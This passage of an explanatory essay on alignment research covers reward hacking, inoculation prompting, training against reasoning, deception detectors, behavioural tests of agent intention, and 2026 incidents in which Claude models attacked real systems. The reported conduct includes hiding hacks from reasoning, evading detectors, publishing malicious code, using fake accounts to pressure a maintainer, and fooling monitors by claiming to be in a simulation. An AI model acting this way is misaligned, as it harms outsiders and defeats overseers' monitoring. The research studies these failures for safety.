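Training other models on the same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. Every model still cheated more than it did after standard training, so a hidden signal that only the original model could pick up can't be the whole explanation.

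Commenters also pointed out that nobody had yet trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They added that training makes an output more likely through whatever change is easiest, which does not necessarily strengthen the computation that originally produced it. The experiment shows that training on correct results does not guarantee good habits. Because it used imitation of selected answers and not full reinforcement learning, it does not show how often ordinary training fails in this way.

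### Requesting the bad behaviour in training

If removing a request to cheat makes a model more likely to cheat unprompted, adding one might make it less likely to. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using models that learned from flawed examples. In one experiment, every example solution returned a fixed value that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt asking for this kind of solution, and left it out when they evaluated the model.

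The idea is that the instruction accounts for the cheating, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Models trained this way cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, a small Qwen model did better than before training, although all its examples were cheats. Presumably it still learned from them to write valid code and follow the required format. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse.

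The method also reduced three other faults: relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and writing abusive replies. Its effect depended on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against excessive agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour when tested before training. Across four settings, the correlation between the strength of this effect and the instruction's later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the Qwen model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions and so did not cheat when asked. They tested only supervised training on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to future work.

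Azarbal and colleagues have since adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, calling it recontextualisation. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the training program then reinforces those answers under a prompt that tolerates it. This reverses the perfect-labels experiment, in which the model wrote its answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating.

But inoculation may confine a bad habit to certain situations instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a prompt that called each one a malicious, evil assistant. Training on such code without inoculation can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The inoculated models still did so under some system prompts, including a benign one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the same danger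 when somebody puts the training phrase, or a close paraphrase, back in the prompt. It tests further training that teaches the model to give its normal, harmless answers even when the phrase is present.

### Training on what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer could try to correct their aims by penalising bad reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effects of training the reasoning directly.

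Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

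Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before. Training on the reasoning is therefore a likely cause of the drop in mentions, whereas the loan experiment with MONA left the cause unclear. The result also fits Byrnes's argument, since the model mentioned fewer of its hacks but apparently hacked no less often. But the run was small, and the figures don't show whether the model was concealing anything on purpose. Training may just have made certain words less likely.

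### Rewards that read internal states

Byrnes suggests basing part of the reward on what the agent is thinking. People seem to work this way. They can feel bad about the suffering of someone far away, even if nobody will ever know whether they helped. In Byrnes's account, the brain learns to detect people from direct experience, such as seeing a face or hearing a voice. The same detector then responds to the thought of a person, but the brain does not retrain it when no person is present. Compassion therefore doesn't fade each time someone ignores a distant stranger and suffers no consequences.

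For the chatbot, a designer could train a detector on the network's internal activity, using conversations in which the designer knows whether the chatbot was trying to deceive. The designer would then freeze the detector and subtract 20 from the chatbot's reward whenever it fires, including in conversations that nobody checks. If it fires on half of all lies, an unchecked lie earns an average of 2 − (0.5 × 20) = −8, and the selective liar no longer earns more than the honest chatbot.

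But training against the detector may weaken it. The chatbot can avoid the penalty by giving up its plan to deceive, or by representing the same plan in a way that the detector misses. If the detector comes to catch only 5% of lies, an unchecked lie earns 2 − (0.05 × 20) = 1 on average, so training rewards lying again. One commenter objected to Byrnes that an agent which learns to get away with lying could also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. The commenter still thought rewards that depend on the agent's internal states would improve on rewards based only on conduct. Byrnes admits to not having explained in detail how such rewards would escape the argument, and notes that some, such as rewards for curiosity, make matters worse.

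Whether a detector keeps working under this pressure probably depends on how easily the network can change its representation without losing the ability being detected. Google's result is a warning but does not test this directly, because a model can drop a word from its written reasoning more easily than it can reorganise the computation behind its answer. A designer who trains against one detector should keep a second out of training as a check, because the first will stop flagging dishonesty whether the chatbot has become honest or has learned to evade it.

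## Testing what a trained agent is trying to do

Good behaviour in training does not reveal what an agent is trying to do, so the designer has to test the agent in a situation where its possible aims would lead to different actions.

### A test procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the aims that would explain everything the agent has done so far.
2. Find a situation in which those aims predict different actions.
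3. Create it by changing one thing about a familiar situation.
4. Run the agent many times with and without the change, and compare.

Suppose a courier robot can see where the vase is and whether the camera is on, and has learned to take the long route. It might be trying to protect the vase, to keep the camera from recording a breakage, or just to stay out of the corridor.

| Situation | Protects the vase | Avoids recorded breakages | Avoids the corridor |
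|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the corridor, camera on | Long route | Long route | Long route |
| Vase in a cupboard, camera on | Short route | Short route | Long route |
| Vase in the corridor, camera off | Long route | Short route | Long route |
| Vase in a cupboard, camera off | Short route | Short route | Long route |

Testers can distinguish all three aims by moving the vase in one test and switching off the camera in another. If they make both changes in the same test and the robot takes the short route, they can't tell whether it aims to protect the vase or to avoid the record.

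The robot must also have learned to respond to whatever the test changes. A Q-learner that never encountered a switched-off camera in training still has its initial Q-values for that situation, so its choice there is little evidence of its aims.

### Putting a number on a behaviour

To compare runs, the designer needs to measure how strongly the agent shows a behaviour. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that gives each policy a number:

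$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies, and a higher number means more of the behaviour. On their account, a behaviour consists of actions, recurs over many episodes, comes in degrees and concerns only some situations or some kinds of action. Their example is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The pattern needs explaining even though no single choice does, because nothing is wrong with the song.

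For the courier, with the vase in the corridor, a useful measure is

$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{short} \mid \text{camera off}) - \pi(\text{short} \mid \text{camera on})$$

A robot that only tries to avoid being recorded scores 1, while one that tries to protect the vase or avoid the corridor scores 0. If a robot takes the short route on 70% of trips with the camera off and 10% with it on, it scores 0.6, the difference between the two rates.

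The measure uses only the probabilities of actions, so the designer can calculate it from a fixed list of situations without running whole episodes. Rachum and colleagues did this in a driving simulator. They picked six situations in which speeding up or changing lanes had caused a crash two steps later, and tracked how likely the policy was to take those actions as training went on. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties.

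The choice of test situations can make the results misleading. A measure of overtaking that uses only situations with a car 20 metres ahead may miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres. A policy may also act senselessly in situations it would never reach on its own, and the measure would count those actions too.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The definition of intention from Ward and colleagues compares expected utilities, so applying it requires knowing what the agent values and believes. They also give a test that needs only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the policy that the agent adopts in environment $M$, the agent behaviourally intends the outcomes $Y$ in the settings $W$ if

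$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma\left(M_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right)$$

and no smaller $Y$ or $W$ would produce a change. On the right is the policy it adopts when those outcomes are certain to be as they would have been under its usual policy $\pi$. The courier that switches off the lamp passes this test for the missing record if it would leave the lamp on once the camera was certain to record nothing.

Ward and colleagues proved that this test agrees with their original definition if the agent adapts optimally. This means that after every such change, the agent adopts a policy with the highest expected utility, and keeps its old policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

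A frozen courier does not meet this condition. Its table has no entry for "the record will be empty anyway", so it keeps switching off the lamp, and the test wrongly indicates no intention. The designer could train a new copy with the guarantee in place, but that would test what the training process favours rather than what the existing policy aims at.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to two agents from earlier studies of CoinRun. The first had learned to run to the end of the level. It still did so when they put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough by itself to explain its policy. The second had trained with coins in many places. It no longer headed for the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin. The definition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which was not feasible.

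The researchers also tested the language model GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting after the user said "apple" but stopped after the user said "banana".

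A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A third prompt that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

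These demonstrations used individual prompts, so they don't provide rates. The testers also had to judge whether a differently worded answer counted as a different policy.

### How close the agent comes to causing an event

After an accident, an investigator may have a policy and a model of the environment but no way to guarantee outcomes. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent's chance of causing an event with the highest and lowest chances that any policy could achieve:

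$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

The intention quotient $\rho$ is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as possible and 0 if it makes it as unlikely as possible. The scope of agency $\sigma$ is how much the agent could have changed the event's probability. For a sequence of states, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence. In the case study, the researchers required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

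The study concerned a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck had blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the result. The program therefore generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. It repeated this for three driving policies:

| Policy | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Conclusion |
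|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method can mistake a side effect for an aim. Suppose the vase breaks on nine in ten trips through the corridor. A courier robot that always takes the short route has a quotient of 1 for breaking the vase and a scope of 0.9, although its only aim is to save three steps. A scenario with the vase on the long route would correct the mistake, because the robot would still take the short route and its quotient would fall to 0.

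Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model of the environment and reveals nothing about what the agent believed, so they claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends both measures from reaching certain states to satisfying a logical formula.

### How well a goal predicts the agent's choices

Another approach asks how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a utility function $U$ and imagine agents that pursue it with every possible degree of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action $d$ in state $s$ is

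$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]\right)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the imagined agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the best action. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real agent best, and measures the improvement over guessing at random among $n$ actions:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

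In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and sees where the cheese is. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores $\log 2$, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it moves at random, it scores 0.

They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent walks to a goal along a windy cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal area, even the best policy scored lower for the true reward, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the program could search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the full goal area did.

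A high score can also mean that the agent avoids the outcome, because $\beta$ may be negative. A courier that always takes the short route and one that always takes the long route both score 0.69 for a utility function that rewards an intact vase, so the designer has to check the sign of $\beta$ as well as the score.

The result depends on the outcomes the designer thinks to measure and on the situations in which the agent acts. In the training building, an agent that wants to protect the vase would make the same choices as one that wants to avoid the corridor, so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it might eventually work better to examine a network's internals, as others did with the plans of Sokoban agents, but they consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

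### Claude's attacks on real systems

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had attacked outside systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet.

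In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), saying that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements about their beliefs.

The possible explanations predict different responses to evidence that the target is real:

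| Explanation | Given stronger signs that the target is real | Told plainly that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Attacks less often | Stops |
| Recklessness | Admits more risk but attacks about as often | May stop |
| Harm to outsiders as an aim | Continues | Continues |

To test what the models were trying to do, the researchers edited what the models had just seen at chosen points in the records and restarted them from there. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, shortly before the point where the model committed to this plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs.

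This fits recklessness better than mistaken belief, though the fit is less clear than it looks from the 88% alone. Only 17% of answers to a follow-up question, pooled over two points in the record, acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems, compared with 10% without the added signs. The model may have accepted that the internet was real without concluding that anyone would get hurt.

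Other results suggest that its mistake was not innocent. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer (27% versus 13%).

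Mythos 5 does not seem to have been trying to harm outsiders. When the preceding output included a plain statement that the system was live and on the public internet, it never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model's own recent actions mattered too. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three turns had passed since. None of the three explanations predicts this. It looks more like a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing.

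The other models fit different explanations. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they made the company look fictitious, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. A mistaken belief, though a biased one, therefore explains most of its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often, so its main fault was failing to check this assumption.

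### The replays in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real harm resulted.

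When AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the attack rate. The model may not have believed this, so the result alone doesn't prove that it was indifferent to the harm. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also asked the model whether an attack would harm real people, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered yes. They found similar results in models from other companies.

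This is stronger evidence of recklessness than Anthropic's replays, because here the model itself admitted the harm. Its answer when questioned could still differ from what it acted on during the task. The results also differ from Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the original plan. The scenarios and wording were different, so a warning that works in one test may not work in another.

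A model can be reckless about harm and still intend to deceive. Under the test from Ward and colleagues, the deception looks like a means to an end, because the fake accounts would have served no purpose if the maintainer had been certain to accept the code. Researchers could check this by replaying the episode with a maintainer who accepts the code immediately. If the model then creates no fake accounts, it created the original ones to get the code accepted.

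### Persistence or avoidance of oversight

A false belief about the target cannot explain every kind of misconduct. Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring of its work, does so, and then falsely denies it. The agent may have weakened the monitoring only because it was too persistent in trying to finish its task, or it may want to avoid oversight.

Researchers can distinguish over-persistence from a wish to avoid oversight by testing the agent when monitoring does not get in the way of its task. An agent that is only trying to finish its work would then leave the monitoring alone, while one that wants to avoid oversight would still weaken it. The false denial needs a separate test, since an agent may deny something to hide it or because it has lost track of what it did. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents.

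How the models reached outside systems doesn't establish what they were trying to do either. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who points out that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their models to outside systems, and AISI did so on purpose.

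### When the agent recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the agent treats the test like the real situation. Suppose an agent attacks only when it thinks the situation is real, and it recognises 95% of tests. It will attack in 5% of tests but in nearly every real situation. In 20 independent tests, it has a 36% chance of never attacking.

Improvements are hard to interpret when models can recognise a test. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models also attacked less, but more often wrote that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports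 that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be examined, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Comparing only the runs in which the model never mentions a test doesn't solve this, because it may recognise the test without saying so. Replaying a real record makes the situation more convincing, but the invented responses may still look artificial, and the model may just continue the misconduct already in the record.

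Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Monitors that accept this reasoning can also miss real harm. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.
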